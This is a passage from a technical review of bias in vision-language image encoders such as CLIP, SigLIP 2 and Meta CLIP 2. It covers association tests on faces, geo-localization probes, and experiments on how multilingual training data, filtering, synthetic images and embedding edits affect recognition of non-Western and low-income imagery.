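$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

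The test result is the difference between the two groups of faces, divided by the standard deviation over all the faces:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Because $d$ measures the gap between the groups relative to the spread of scores, very small differences in similarity can produce a large value. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, then at a $d$ of 0.5 a random face from $X$ outscores a random face from $Y$ about 64% of the time.

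Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, applied such tests to 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The people pictured all volunteered in the United States and stated their own race. The portraits have the same white background and neutral expression, so scenery can't explain the results. The tests used words and phrases that psychologists connect with belonging in America, rather than the word "American". The "we" words, for example, included "our", "us" and "here", and the "they" words included "them" and "others". For whole phrases, Wolfe and Caliskan used a simpler version of the formula that compares one phrase with two groups of faces. The table gives the effect sizes for CLIP, with positive numbers meaning a closer association with white faces than with the other group.

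| Words or phrase | White vs Asian | White vs Black | White vs Latina/o |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We" words instead of "they" words | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| "someone who is patriotic" | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| "someone who is an immigrant to America" | −1.19 | −0.22 | −1.41 |
| "someone who treats people of all races and backgrounds equally" | −1.31 | −1.96 | −0.37 |

The immigrant phrase gives the clearest evidence for the claim in the paper's title. Assuming a bell curve, an Asian face is closer to the phrase than a white face about 80% of the time. The evidence is weaker for Black faces, which CLIP places as close to the "we" words as white faces. Results also differ between models. SLIP, a relative of CLIP trained on 15 million pairs, places Latina/o faces closer to the "we" words than white faces, with a $d$ of 0.49.

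Wolfe and Caliskan also tested BLIP, which combines a similar encoder with a text generator. When they asked whether the person pictured was an American, BLIP's answer was yes for 96.7% of the white volunteers, 68.5% of the Black ones, 61.1% of the Latina/o ones and 2.8% of the Asian ones. When they asked what state the person lived in, its answer was "China" for 53.2% of the Asian volunteers. The text generator may have contributed to these answers, so they don't measure the encoder alone.

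Another of their experiments is more relevant to locating news photographs. They scored a racially balanced set of 432 faces against the text "a photo of someone who lives in" followed by the name of a US state, and kept the 108 highest-scoring faces for each state. With CLIP, the share of Black faces among those 108 correlated at 0.90 with the Black share of the state's population. CLIP also overrepresented Black and Asian faces relative to the census. The faces were the only clue to location in these pictures, so CLIP's embeddings clearly connect race with place.

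*Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) extended the question to other nationalities. It matched face photographs from another dataset, FairFace, with texts of the form "A [trait] person from [country]" in three models: BLIP-2 and two versions of CLIP, LaCLIP and OpenCLIP. For positive traits, all three linked white faces most often with Ukraine rather than a Western country. BLIP-2 linked South Asian faces with Bhutan for nearly every positive trait, often in 80% to 98% of cases, although Bhutan has fewer than a million people and India has more than a billion. A face has no correct nationality, so these figures don't measure accuracy, but they suggest that the associations encoders make between appearance and nationality can be erratic as well as skewed toward the West.

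### How far the training data predicts these associations

Changing an encoder's training data would do little to fix its associations if they came mainly from its design. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets, with 55 architectures and between 102 million and 5 billion parameters. They ran 26 association tests on each model, which gave 3,406 effect sizes. They then fitted a regression to predict effect size from the model's architecture, number of parameters, dataset and dataset size.

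Only the choice of dataset had a statistically significant effect. The baseline was CC12M, whose builders had replaced people's names with a generic word for a person. Compared with this baseline, effect sizes were on average 0.35 higher for models trained on OpenAI's data, 0.33 higher for LAION and 0.36 higher for DataComp. The largest difference was 0.61, for DFN, whose builders selected its data with a neural network trained for filtering. The other large web collections were all between 0.31 and 0.40 above the baseline, so the result mostly reflects lower effect sizes for CC12M and higher ones for DFN, and switching from LAION to DataComp should make little difference.

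The tests also cover less than the word "bias" suggests, because they measure associations with pleasant and unpleasant things. Of the 26 tests, 8 compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. An encoder that places flowers near pleasant words accurately reflects how people feel about them, and these tests showed stronger effects in models that performed better overall. Some of the apparent bias from a well-filtered dataset may therefore be a sign of better training. The remaining tests concern gender, age, and European Americans compared with African Americans. When Ghate and colleagues compared faces with pleasant and unpleasant words, the average result for race was the opposite of the human stereotype.

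All the tests are in English, and none involves a country. They support the view that data matters more than architecture for what an encoder associates with people, but applying this to Ethiopian street scenes is an inference. The 131 models were also not built for a controlled comparison, so those trained on different datasets may differ in ways the regression did not include, such as training length.

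### Predicting the country from the embedding

Pouget and colleagues introduced a test that avoids English labels altogether. Their geo-localization probe is a simple linear classifier trained to predict a photograph's country or region from its image embedding. The encoder itself stays fixed. The researchers take 5, 10 or 25 training images per place and stack the embeddings in a table $E$, with one row per image. A second table $C$ has one column per place, with a 1 where the image belongs to that place and a 0 elsewhere. The probe's weights are

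$$W=(E^{\top}E+\lambda I)^{-1}E^{\top}C$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the constant $\lambda$ keeps the weights small so that the probe does not fit its few examples too closely. Multiplying a new image's embedding by $W$ gives one score per place, and the probe predicts the place with the highest score.

The English-only SigLIP model reached 32.0% accuracy with 10 images for each of GeoDE's six regions and 38.9% with 25, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Pouget and colleagues found that such probes distinguish between encoders trained on different data much better than zero-shot accuracy on GeoDE does, because all the encoders already score above 90% on the zero-shot test.

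A good probe result shows only that the embedding contains information about place. A probe could identify African kitchens because the encoder places them near sheds, and the same embedding would then lead to wrong labels. It could also rely on clues that have little to do with a country, such as the quality of local phone cameras. In Dollar Street, it might even rely on features of a particular home, since all the Canadian photographs come from the same one. A news tool also may not use the information a probe finds. For example, a system that compares images with captions by similarity score does not use the probe's trained weights.

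### Newer and better models

Tschannen and colleagues ran several of these tests on SigLIP 2 in February 2025 and found that it was better than SigLIP at identifying where a picture came from, but about as uneven in recognizing what it showed. In the large version, probe accuracy for GeoDE regions with 10 training images per region rose from 36.2% for SigLIP to 44.4% for SigLIP 2. Zero-shot accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 52.1% to 55.2%. But the gaps in accuracy between income groups on Dollar Street and between regions on GeoDE shrank very little or not at all.

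The large SigLIP model associated random images with "men" over "women" more than 85% of the time, and in SigLIP 2 this fell to about 57%, where 50% would be even. The developers had filtered the training data specifically to reduce gender imbalances, but for geography they relied on drawing 10% of the pairs from non-English pages. SigLIP 2 also differs from its predecessor in many other ways, including its training tasks, so neither result can be attributed to the data alone. General improvement seems to have had little effect on the regional and income gaps.

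A September 2026 study of other image models suggests that general improvement can widen the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between images from high-income and low-income households. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) introduces a score that predicts how well a classifier will handle unfamiliar photographs. The score compares how much the classifier's output varies between two images of the same category with how much it varies between images of different categories. Across 27 ImageNet classifiers, models with higher scores were more accurate on a sample of 1,600 Dollar Street images (rank correlation 0.940). The correlation was 0.873 for high-income households and 0.777 for low-income ones. Higher-scoring models also had larger gaps between the two groups (correlation 0.752).

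The relative gap did not grow. Suppose a better model raises accuracy from 30% to 36% in poor homes and from 60% to 72% in rich ones. Both groups improve by a fifth, so the relative gap stays the same, but the absolute gap widens from 30 points to 36. Mahbub and Biswas found a correlation of −0.378 between their score and the relative gap, which they report as not significant. With 27 models, a rank correlation becomes significant at the 5% level at about 0.38, so theirs falls just short. Better models may well be slowly closing the relative gap, and testing more models could settle the question.

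All 27 models learned from ImageNet's category labels instead of web captions, so they are not CLIP-style encoders, and the result is less direct evidence about CLIP. But because an income gap also appears in these models, which never learned to match pictures with captions, contrastive training cannot be its only source. ImageNet's pictures, much like CLIP's, come mostly from a few Western countries, so the choice of pictures is a more likely common cause than the training method.

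## Pretraining experiments: the same model trained on different data

To test whether training data cause the bias, researchers train the same network several times on the same number of image-text pairs and change only which pairs it gets. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the data must be the cause. Audits of training data and tests of finished encoders cannot prove this, because published encoders also differ in size, training time and method.

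In the experiments below, researchers changed the caption language, the dataset size or the filter. None selected image-text pairs by country, so the data can differ in more than geography. For example, dropping an English-only rule adds pictures from Iran and Brazil, but it also adds pairs from different kinds of website and reduces the share of English captions. The experiments therefore measure the effect of selection rules that developers use, and only indirectly the effect of adding pictures from countries such as Iran.

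### English-only and global data

In 2024, Pouget and colleagues trained small SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI, Google's private collection of web images. The English version contains only images with English captions, while the global version includes captions in all languages. The translated version is the global version with its non-English captions put into English by Google Translate. Each model trained on 10 billion image-caption pairs. The team trained three models per version from different random starting points to measure how much results vary by chance.

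The table gives average accuracy in percent. COCO is a standard set of captioned everyday photographs. Its two rows show how often the right caption ranks first for a picture, and how often the right picture ranks first for a caption.

| Test | English | Global | Global, translated | Translated minus English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 43.84 | 46.18 | 49.46 | +5.62 |
| Dollar Street (household items) | 48.52 | 48.82 | 49.96 | +1.44 |
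| GeoDE (common objects) | 91.82 | 92.00 | 92.84 | +1.02 |
| MaRVL (concepts chosen by native speakers) | 68.30 | 69.09 | 69.96 | +1.66 |
| ImageNet | 70.36 | 66.81 | 68.23 | −2.13 |
| COCO, picture to caption | 59.28 | 55.81 | 54.00 | −5.28 |
| COCO, caption to picture | 42.91 | 38.09 | 37.78 | −5.13 |

All the differences in the last column are statistically significant, but they vary a lot in size. The landmark gain amounts to about 87 of the 1,542 test images. Scores on the other three cultural tests changed by less than two points, which is less than the loss on ImageNet. COCO's pictures, like ImageNet's, come mostly from a few Western countries, and these two benchmarks are often the only ones developers report. Pouget and colleagues think English-only filtering became standard because it works well by these measures.

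More than half of the landmark gain came from translating the captions. Without translation, the global data raised landmark accuracy by only 2.3 points, and its lead on Dollar Street was within the variation between runs. The candidate names in the landmark test were in English, so a model trained on Persian captions may have learned what the Milad Tower looks like without connecting it to its English name. Part of the English-only model's weakness therefore probably comes from a shortage of English names for foreign places.

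That model mistook Tehran's Milad Tower for Toronto's CN Tower and São Paulo's cathedral for the Notre-Dame Basilica of Montreal, while the model trained on global data got both right. Pouget and colleagues describe a tendency to pick similar-looking landmarks in English-speaking countries, but they only give examples and don't count the cases.

On Dollar Street, training on the translated data narrowed the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest households from 32.5 points to 27.4. Accuracy rose for Africa and South America and fell for North America and Europe. The English-only rule accounts for about a sixth of this model's income gap. The rest could come from other features of web data, or from harder photographs and labels.

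The regional results are less encouraging for news. On MaRVL, the translated data helped with concepts from Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin speakers, but made little difference for Swahili and Tamil, which are spoken in the regions that the news comparisons focus on. The web has so few Swahili pages that including all of them adds very little.

### What the image encoder retains about place

The effects were larger when Pouget and colleagues replaced the text encoder with a simple classifier trained to predict a photograph's origin from its image embedding. The table shows accuracy with 25 training images per place.

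| Place to predict | English | Global | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE, region | 38.9 | 49.6 | 50.4 |
| GeoDE, country | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| Dollar Street, country | 24.4 | 30.1 | 29.2 |
| Crossmodal-3600, country | 26.0 | 34.8 | 33.9 |

Translation made almost no difference here, which fits the idea that it mainly helps the text encoder. Caption language, such as Japanese captions helping the model recognize pictures of Japan, can't explain the gain, because the gain was just as large when all the captions were translated into English.

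This is the clearest evidence that English-only data leave the image encoder with less information about where a picture comes from. It does not establish that the encoder is much worse at recognizing objects. The translated data raised GeoDE country prediction by 13.3 points and object recognition by one point, though the object test left little room for improvement.

### Combining English and global data

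Pouget and colleagues propose training on global data first and finishing with a short period on English pairs alone. They found that 50,000 steps of English training, out of about 610,000 in total, were often enough. Anyone who already has a global model can therefore add the English stage with less than a twelfth of the steps needed to train a new model. The alternative is to mix the two kinds of data throughout, which gives English pairs extra weight because they are also part of the global set.

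| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.84 | 70.36 |
| Translated, then English for the last sixth | 45.91 | 70.33 |
| English, then translated for the last sixth | 46.24 | 68.45 |
| Mixed, five parts English to one part translated | 46.43 | 70.28 |
| Mixed, equal parts | 48.31 | 69.67 |
| Translated only | 49.46 | 68.23 |

Finishing training in English restores ImageNet accuracy but keeps only a little over a third of the landmark gain. Mixing English and translated data in equal parts seems better, because it keeps about four-fifths of the gain and loses 0.7 points on ImageNet. Differences of half a point mean little, since the figures for combined data have no error margins and are slightly erratic. For example, a mixture with two parts English to one part translated did slightly worse on landmarks than the five-to-one mixture.

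The order of the training data also matters. A model that starts in English and finishes on translated data loses almost as much on ImageNet as one trained without the English phase, and it gains less on landmarks.

### Translating captions and filtering again

Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, found that global data improved performance on ImageNet. A loss on ImageNet makes it hard to persuade developers to use such data. They took 128 million almost unfiltered pairs from DataComp and translated the captions with NLLB, an open model that covers 200 languages. They then scored every pair with a filtering network and kept the best. They trained a small CLIP model on each selection for the same number of steps, enough to process 128 million pairs, including repeats.

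| Training set | Pairs kept (millions) | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 16.0 | 28.3 | 66.6 |
| Original captions in all languages | 25.6 | 31.6 | 68.8 |
| The same pairs, translated after filtering | 25.6 | 30.4 | 66.8 |
| Translated before filtering | 25.6 | 32.9 | 70.9 |
| Original and translated selections together | 51.2 | 33.6 | 72.5 |

Translating the captions without filtering again made the model worse. Many captions are strings of short phrases that a translation model handles badly, and NLLB altered captions that were already in English. The gain came from filtering again after translation, because the filter then chose different images. English captions make up about a third of the raw pool but most of what the filter selects from the original captions. After translation, most of the selected pairs came from other languages, and the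 two selections shared only about two-thirds of their images.

The new pictures differed from those with English captions in kind as well as origin. A simple classifier using CLIP embeddings could tell images with English captions from the rest 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The captions also differed, even after both sets had gone through the translation model. English and non-English captions scored 0.62 for similarity, while two samples of the same kind of caption score about 0.96.

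Training on the top 30% of pairs with translation, rather than without it, raised accuracy on GeoDE in every region, by 4.2 points on average and by 5.5 points for Africa, the largest gain. Nguyen and colleagues did not expect Africa to gain the most, since African languages make up a tiny part of the training set. French or Portuguese pages may have supplied some African pictures. Africa may also have had the most room to improve.

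### Why the two studies disagree about ImageNet

Both teams found that training on pairs with non-English captions improves recognition of pictures from outside the West. But compared with English-only data, training on translated global data lowered the ImageNet score by 2.1 points in Pouget and colleagues' experiments and raised it by 4.6 points in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

The most likely reason is that the teams had different numbers of English pairs. Nguyen and colleagues had 16 million good ones, so their English-only model was trained on each about eight times, and adding other languages replaced repeats with new images. WebLI has about 10 billion images, so Pouget and colleagues probably had billions of English pairs, and every non-English pair replaced an English one that would have helped on ImageNet. This explanation fits the results of longer training. When Nguyen and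 colleagues trained ten times as long, the combined set's lead over the original captions grew from 2.0 points to 4.2. The number of pairs doesn't fully explain the lead, because an equally large set of original captions did worse than the combined set.

Filtering probably matters as well. Pouget and colleagues used almost none in their main experiment. In a smaller one, they used a quality filter trained on global data to discard about 60% of the pairs, and the ImageNet loss shrank to 0.6 points and the landmark gain to 2.5 points. But that experiment used one billion pairs instead of ten billion, with one model per version, so the filter may not explain all of the difference.

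The models in the two studies also differed widely in ImageNet accuracy, which was around 30% in one and 70% in the other. The result from Pouget and colleagues is the better guide for a company with billions of English pairs. Avoiding a loss on ImageNet is possible, but it takes good filtering, more training or both.

### From one billion pairs to a hundred billion

Collecting more data of every kind is another way to get more pictures of rarely photographed places. In February 2025, Wang and colleagues tried this with 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times as many as the largest earlier collections, and applied no quality or language filter. They trained SigLIP models of three sizes on 1%, 10% or all of the data. Every model processed 100 billion pairs in total, so training made a hundred passes over the smallest dataset and one over the largest.

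Their main tables give error rates, which are easy to misread as accuracy, so the table below converts the results for the largest network into accuracy. The last two rows show how accurately an image's origin can be predicted from its embedding, with 10 training images per place.

| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| COCO, picture to caption | 51.4 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
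| Landmarks | 52.0 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Dollar Street, household items | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| GeoDE, common objects | 94.0 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Dollar Street, country | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| GeoDE, region | 45.4 | 52.4 | 55.3 |

Wang and colleagues found that increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on the Western benchmarks but significantly improved results on the cultural ones. Most of that improvement was in predicting where a picture came from. Landmark recognition had improved most by 10 billion pairs, and network size affected it more than the last tenfold increase in data did. With 10 billion pairs, landmark accuracy was 39.0% for the smallest network, 53.6% for the middle one and 59.9% for the largest. This comparison does not hold compute fixed, because larger networks use more.

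More data narrowed the gap between the richest and poorest households only in the smallest network, although Wang and colleagues conclude that scale reduces the disparity between groups. The gap in that network fell from 32.5 points to 29.0 as the data grew from 1 billion to 100 billion pairs. In the middle network it rose slightly, from 29.7 to 30.4, and in the largest it stayed at about 32. With all the data, the largest network recognized 34.1% of the items in the poorest homes and 66.1% in the richest. The gaps between GeoDE's regions did shrink, and in the largest network Africa ended 2.7 points behind Europe.

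Changing the mix of languages takes fewer resources than collecting ten times as much data. Seven languages, including Swahili, Hindi and Bengali, together made up 0.8% of the image-text pairs. When Wang and colleagues raised each to 1%, image search improved a lot in those languages and became slightly worse in the others.

Wang and colleagues attached the middle-sized encoders to PaliGemma, a Google multimodal language model that answers questions about images, and found that its performance did not consistently improve as the encoder's dataset grew. Most of the test tasks had nothing to do with geography, so a regional improvement might not have shown up in the results.

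### What quality filters cost

Wang and colleagues also tested filters separately from language. They trained the middle-sized network on three datasets of 5 billion pairs each. The first was an unfiltered sample of English pairs, and the second was the English pairs that CLIP scored highest. They selected the third with their own classifier, trained on multilingual web data to recognize captions that fit their images. The table shows accuracy after training on 30 billion pairs, again converted from error rates.

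| Test | Unfiltered English | CLIP-filtered | Filtered by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| Landmarks | 55.8 | 53.6 | 29.8 |
| Dollar Street, household items | 50.6 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Dollar Street, country | 27.5 | 17.2 | 12.2 |
| GeoDE, country | 31.2 | 21.8 | 13.2 |

CLIP-filtering raised the encoder's score by 0.4 points on ImageNet and by three points on matching pictures to captions in COCO, but lowered it by about ten points on predicting a photograph's country. Since both training datasets were in English, a preference for English captions can't explain the loss. The filter must have removed pictures or captions that carry information about place.

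The classifier did more damage, although it was trained on many languages. It almost halved landmark accuracy but improved recognition of household items, so an average over "cultural" tests could have hidden both changes. A likely reason for the drop on landmarks is that the classifier had little basis for scoring captions made up of unfamiliar names, which would also be a problem for news captions.

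### SigLIP 2: one-tenth non-English data

Google DeepMind followed the advice of Pouget and colleagues when it took a tenth of SigLIP 2's training pairs from non-English pages. That share is very close to the one in their experiment's mixture of five parts English data to one part global data. If about 35% of global data is in English, as Wang and colleagues found, then about 11% of the pairs in that mixture are non-English. The mixture kept almost half of the landmark gain with no clear loss on ImageNet. SigLIP 2 may benefit less from its non-English pairs, since the experiment used translated captions.

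Tschannen and colleagues' published results allow a comparison with the original SigLIP, which was trained on English captions. The income gap is the difference in Dollar Street accuracy, in percentage points, between the income groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. The country predictions use 10 training images per place.

| Network size and image width | Landmarks, SigLIP → SigLIP 2 | GeoDE country, SigLIP → SigLIP 2 | Income gap, SigLIP → SigLIP 2 |
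|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million parameters, 256 pixels | 47.7 → 52.5 | 13.3 → 22.7 | 30.2 → 29.7 |
| 303 million, 256 pixels | 56.7 → 64.5 | 22.1 → 34.5 | 32.0 → 31.1 |
| 400 million, 224 pixels | 74.1 → 65.6 | 31.9 → 38.1 | 30.5 → 29.7 |
| 400 million, 384 pixels | 71.7 → 68.6 | 36.5 → 45.2 | 29.2 → 28.1 |

SigLIP 2 predicts countries much better than SigLIP at every size, but its landmark results are mixed. The 400-million-parameter SigLIP recognized 74.1% of landmarks, more than any SigLIP 2 model, including one with a billion parameters. It also beat mSigLIP, a multilingual version of about the same size, which recognized 57.5%. English-only training therefore does not always lead to poor landmark recognition. These models differ in more than their data, so the comparison does not overturn the controlled experiment, but it shows that other choices can matter more than the language mix.

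Increasing the image resolution of the smallest SigLIP 2 network from 256 to 512 pixels raised landmark accuracy from 52.5% to 57.6%, nearly as much as Pouget and colleagues gained by changing the data. The income gap did not narrow. It was 29.7 points at 256 pixels and 30.8 at 512.

### Meta CLIP 2: balancing each language separately

*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, July 2025) criticizes SigLIP 2 for favouring English at the expense of other languages. It trains its models on original captions from the whole web, without machine translation or CLIP-filtering, and extends OpenAI's method of limiting the number of image-text pairs per search query.

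For each language, the team compiled a list of words, phrases and article titles from Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary database. Software drops any pair whose caption contains no entry from the list for its language. Separate lists avoid confusion over words such as "mit", which is a university in English and means "with" in German. If $c_i$ captions contain entry $i$, the software samples pairs for that entry with probability

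$$p_i=\min\left(1,\frac{t}{c_i}\right)$$

With a threshold $t$ of 170,000, the software samples an entry found in 17 million captions at a rate of 1%, and it keeps every pair that contains a rare entry. The same threshold would be far too high for a language with few web pages, because hardly any of its common words would exceed it. Chuang and colleagues therefore choose a threshold $t_\ell$ for each language $\ell$ so that rare entries have the same share of all matches as in English, about 6%:

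$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,c_i<t_\ell}c_i}{\sum_i c_i}\approx 0.06$$

This protects rare words in Swahili from being swamped by common ones, but it offers no similar protection for countries. A Kenyan or Indian news site that publishes in English still competes with American sites for the same common words.

The project page, Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025), compares large networks of identical design trained on different parts of the data.

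| Training data | Pairs seen (billions) | ImageNet | Landmarks | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 | 80.4 | 52.8 | 37.2 | 93.4 |
| All other languages | 17 | 71.4 | 68.6 | 35.7 | 91.7 |
| All languages | 13 | 79.5 | 65.8 | 37.2 | 94.3 |
| All languages | 29 | 81.3 | 69.0 | 37.9 | 93.4 |

The two models that saw 13 billion pairs give the fairest comparison. Adding other languages without translation raised landmark accuracy by 13 points, more than twice the gain that Pouget and colleagues found. Dollar Street accuracy did not change, and ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

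With 29 billion pairs, ImageNet accuracy rose above the English-only result. English makes up 44% of the data, so this model trained on about as many English pairs as the English-only one, plus 16 billion others. Meta FAIR concludes that the other languages helped with English tasks. They may have, but the model also trained on more than twice as many pairs in total. Separating the two effects would require an English-only model trained on 29 billion pairs. Network size matters too, because a smaller network trained on 29 billion pairs in all languages still scored 0.7 points lower on ImageNet than its English-only counterpart.

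Balancing also affects accuracy. In tests with a much smaller network, putting all languages into one list cut ImageNet accuracy from 67.5% to 62.1%. Using separate lists with separate thresholds raised it to 64.7%. Some of the trade-off between global coverage and ImageNet accuracy therefore comes from how developers select global data.

### How much of the gap remains

The income gap still ranges from 28.1 to 33.3 points across the SigLIP 2 models, all wider than the 27.4-point gap of the small model that Pouget and colleagues trained on translated data in 2024. We can't tell from Meta FAIR's averages whether Meta CLIP 2 has a smaller gap. Meta FAIR's Dollar Street figures also can't be compared with Google's figures for SigLIP 2. They are almost 20 points lower, although the two encoders perform similarly on ImageNet, so the scoring must differ.

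New training data improves recognition of landmarks much more than recognition of household items, probably because of which pictures people put on the web. Iranian sites have many pictures of the Milad Tower labeled with its name, and an English-only filter discards most of them. Few sites in any language show the kitchen of a family living on less than $200 a month, so removing the filter adds few such pictures. If this explanation is right, closing the gap for household items will require new photographs.

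A news photograph can resemble either a landmark image or a household one. Recognizing a parliament building in Nairobi is much like recognizing a landmark, so broader training data could improve the result by far more than the one or two points typical of household objects. A picture of an unnamed street in the same city is closer to a household image. With broader data, the encoder may get better at guessing that the picture shows Kenya, as the country predictions suggest, but not much better at recognizing what is happening there.

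## Experiments on what can be changed after pretraining

Most developers of news tools can't afford to train an encoder on billions of image-text pairs, so they start from a pretrained one. Pouget and colleagues' method of adding a short stage of English training is cheap only if the developer already has a model trained on global data. Researchers have tried less expensive changes, including further training on a small set of new images, editing the embeddings with a formula, and connecting the encoder to a different language model. None of the experiments below used news photographs.

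### Further training on synthetic images

CLIP often confuses Yuelao, the Chinese god of marriage, with Taishang Laojun, a Daoist patriarch, because both look like elderly Chinese deities. People who know the tradition tell them apart by Yuelao's red thread or Taishang Laojun's alchemy furnace. Ordinary contrastive training does little to teach an encoder these details, because pictures of the two seldom appear in the same batch. Huang, Fan and colleagues tried to fix this in *CultureCLIP* (July 2025) by generating pairs of easily confused concepts and training CLIP to separate them.

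1. They drew up a grid of 229 countries and eight categories, such as food, clothing, architecture and festivals. Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal language model, selected suitable concepts from Wikipedia and proposed others for each country.
2. For each concept, Qwen2.5-VL named a "twin" that looks similar but has a different cultural meaning.
3. It then wrote short captions that placed each concept in various settings but always included its main visual features. For soup dumplings, these were thin wrappers and bamboo baskets.
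4. Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, turned the captions into pictures. This produced almost 100,000 pairs of twins, each twin with a name, a caption and an image.
5. The team trained a small CLIP model further on these pairs.

For a batch of $N$ images $I_i$ with correct texts $T_i$ and twins' texts $T_i^-$, the main part of the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(I_i,T_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s(I_i,T_k)/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s(I_i,T_k^-)/\tau}}$$

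Here $s$ is the similarity score, and $\tau$ corresponds to $1/t$ in CLIP's original loss. The new second sum in the denominator guarantees that the loss compares a picture of Yuelao with the text for its twin, so the encoder has to use the details that distinguish them. A second term compares each text with the images in the usual way. Huang and colleagues apply the loss to both twins, once with the captions (weighted 0.3) and once with the concept names alone (weighted 0.7).

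The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additions to them. When they updated all the weights instead, accuracy fell sharply, probably because the new data overwrote what CLIP had learned.

The table shows accuracy in percent on three cultural tests. In GlobalRG-Grounding, the encoder chooses which of four items from the same country appears in a picture. In GlobalRG-Retrieval, it chooses the country that a dish, garment or other item comes from. In CROPE, it chooses between two concepts.

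| Further training | GlobalRG-Grounding | GlobalRG-Retrieval | CROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 63.98 | 78.22 | 74.69 |
| Captions only, no twins in the loss | 66.95 | 77.43 | 79.19 |
| Captions and names, no twins in the loss | 67.29 | 77.27 | 79.25 |
| Captions and names, with twins, equal weights | 67.12 | 78.25 | 78.60 |
| CultureCLIP (with twins, more weight on names) | 69.47 | 78.60 | 78.84 |

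CultureCLIP gained 5.5 points on the first test and 4.2 on the third. On standard tests, its score for matching pictures and captions rose from 65.4% to 66.3% on COCO and from 89.0% to 89.3% on Flickr30k, and its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 63.37%.

The twins contributed less than one would expect from the design. With equal weights, adding them to the loss raised the score by a point on GlobalRG-Retrieval and slightly lowered it on the other two tests. The 69.47% score came from the best of three weightings, and the other two scored 65.93% and 67.12%. Huang and colleagues argue that twins are essential because a version without them scored only 46.05% on GlobalRG-Grounding. But the version in the second row also had no twins and scored 66.95%. The low score almost exactly matches the result of a run without LoRA, so the absence of LoRA is the more likely cause.

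Some of the twins may also be badly chosen. The example the team gave Qwen2.5-VL pairs the erhu, a two-stringed fiddle, with the guzheng, a large zither. Both instruments are Chinese, and they look very different.

For news, GlobalRG-Retrieval is the most relevant of the three tests because its questions are about the country, and CultureCLIP gained only 0.4 points on it. The tests cover cultural items such as food and clothing, but not news events or the identification of people. Better recognition of festival dress could help with a photograph of a religious procession, but would help little with one of a flood. NewsRECON tried further training on newspaper images, which is closer to the task.

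Synthetic images can also introduce stereotypes. Qwen2.5-VL selected the concepts, described them, wrote the captions and graded the pictures, so an error it made about a country could pass every check. Because each caption repeats a concept's typical features, an encoder might learn to associate Japan with kimonos, although most people in news photographs from Japan wear ordinary clothes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their grader may be biased and that synthetic images may differ from real ones, but they did not test for stereotypes.

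The human ratings give some cause for concern. Three experts scored a sample of the images that had passed the quality filter, from 1 to 5, for how faithfully they showed the culture. Pictures of daily life averaged 4.10, but architecture and art averaged only 2.92. Qwen2.5-VL gave architecture and art about 4. Buildings are often the best clue to where a news photograph was taken, so errors in how they are shown would matter most. Training only on the images that passed the filter made almost no difference to accuracy.

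### Editing the embeddings

Another method takes less compute because it leaves the encoder's weights alone and changes the embeddings it produces. *IndicFairFace* (Mohsin, Khan and colleagues, February 2026) used this method to make encoders associate the word "Indian" more evenly with faces from different parts of India. Earlier face datasets had treated Indians as a single group.

They collected portraits from Wikimedia Commons and web searches for India's 28 states and eight union territories, balanced at 100 images of men and 100 of women for each. The balance is partly artificial, because they found only 13 pictures of women for one union territory, Dadra and Nagar Haveli and Daman and Diu, and added flipped, rotated and recoloured copies to reach 100. Searches such as "Nagaland man face" may also favour people who look typical of a state.

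For the audit, the team ranked half of the 7,200 faces by their similarity to "Indian person" and took the top 500. With OpenCLIP, SigLIP and MetaCLIP models, 45% to 50% of the 500 came from Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Puducherry and Gujarat, which together would have about 14% in an even split. Nagaland, Mizoram and several other north-eastern states each had less than 0.5%, compared with 2.8% in an even split.

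To correct this, Mohsin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate embeddings for "An Indian person" from those for phrases such as "A Chinese person" and "A Pakistani person". The classifier's weights define a direction $\hat w$, scaled to length one, along which the two groups differ. The next step removes that direction from an embedding $v$:

$$v'=(I-\hat w\hat w^{\top})v$$

They repeated this until a new classifier did no better than guessing, then blended the result with the original embedding to limit the damage. Finally, they added a multiple of $t$, the text embedding for the target phrase:

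$$v''=v'+2\,(S_{\text{before}}-S_{\text{after}})\,t$$

$S_{\text{before}}$ and $S_{\text{after}}$ are the similarity scores with the target phrase before and after the removal. If $t$ has length one, this step adds back twice the similarity lost. Before any rescaling, the face is therefore closer to "Indian person" than it was originally.

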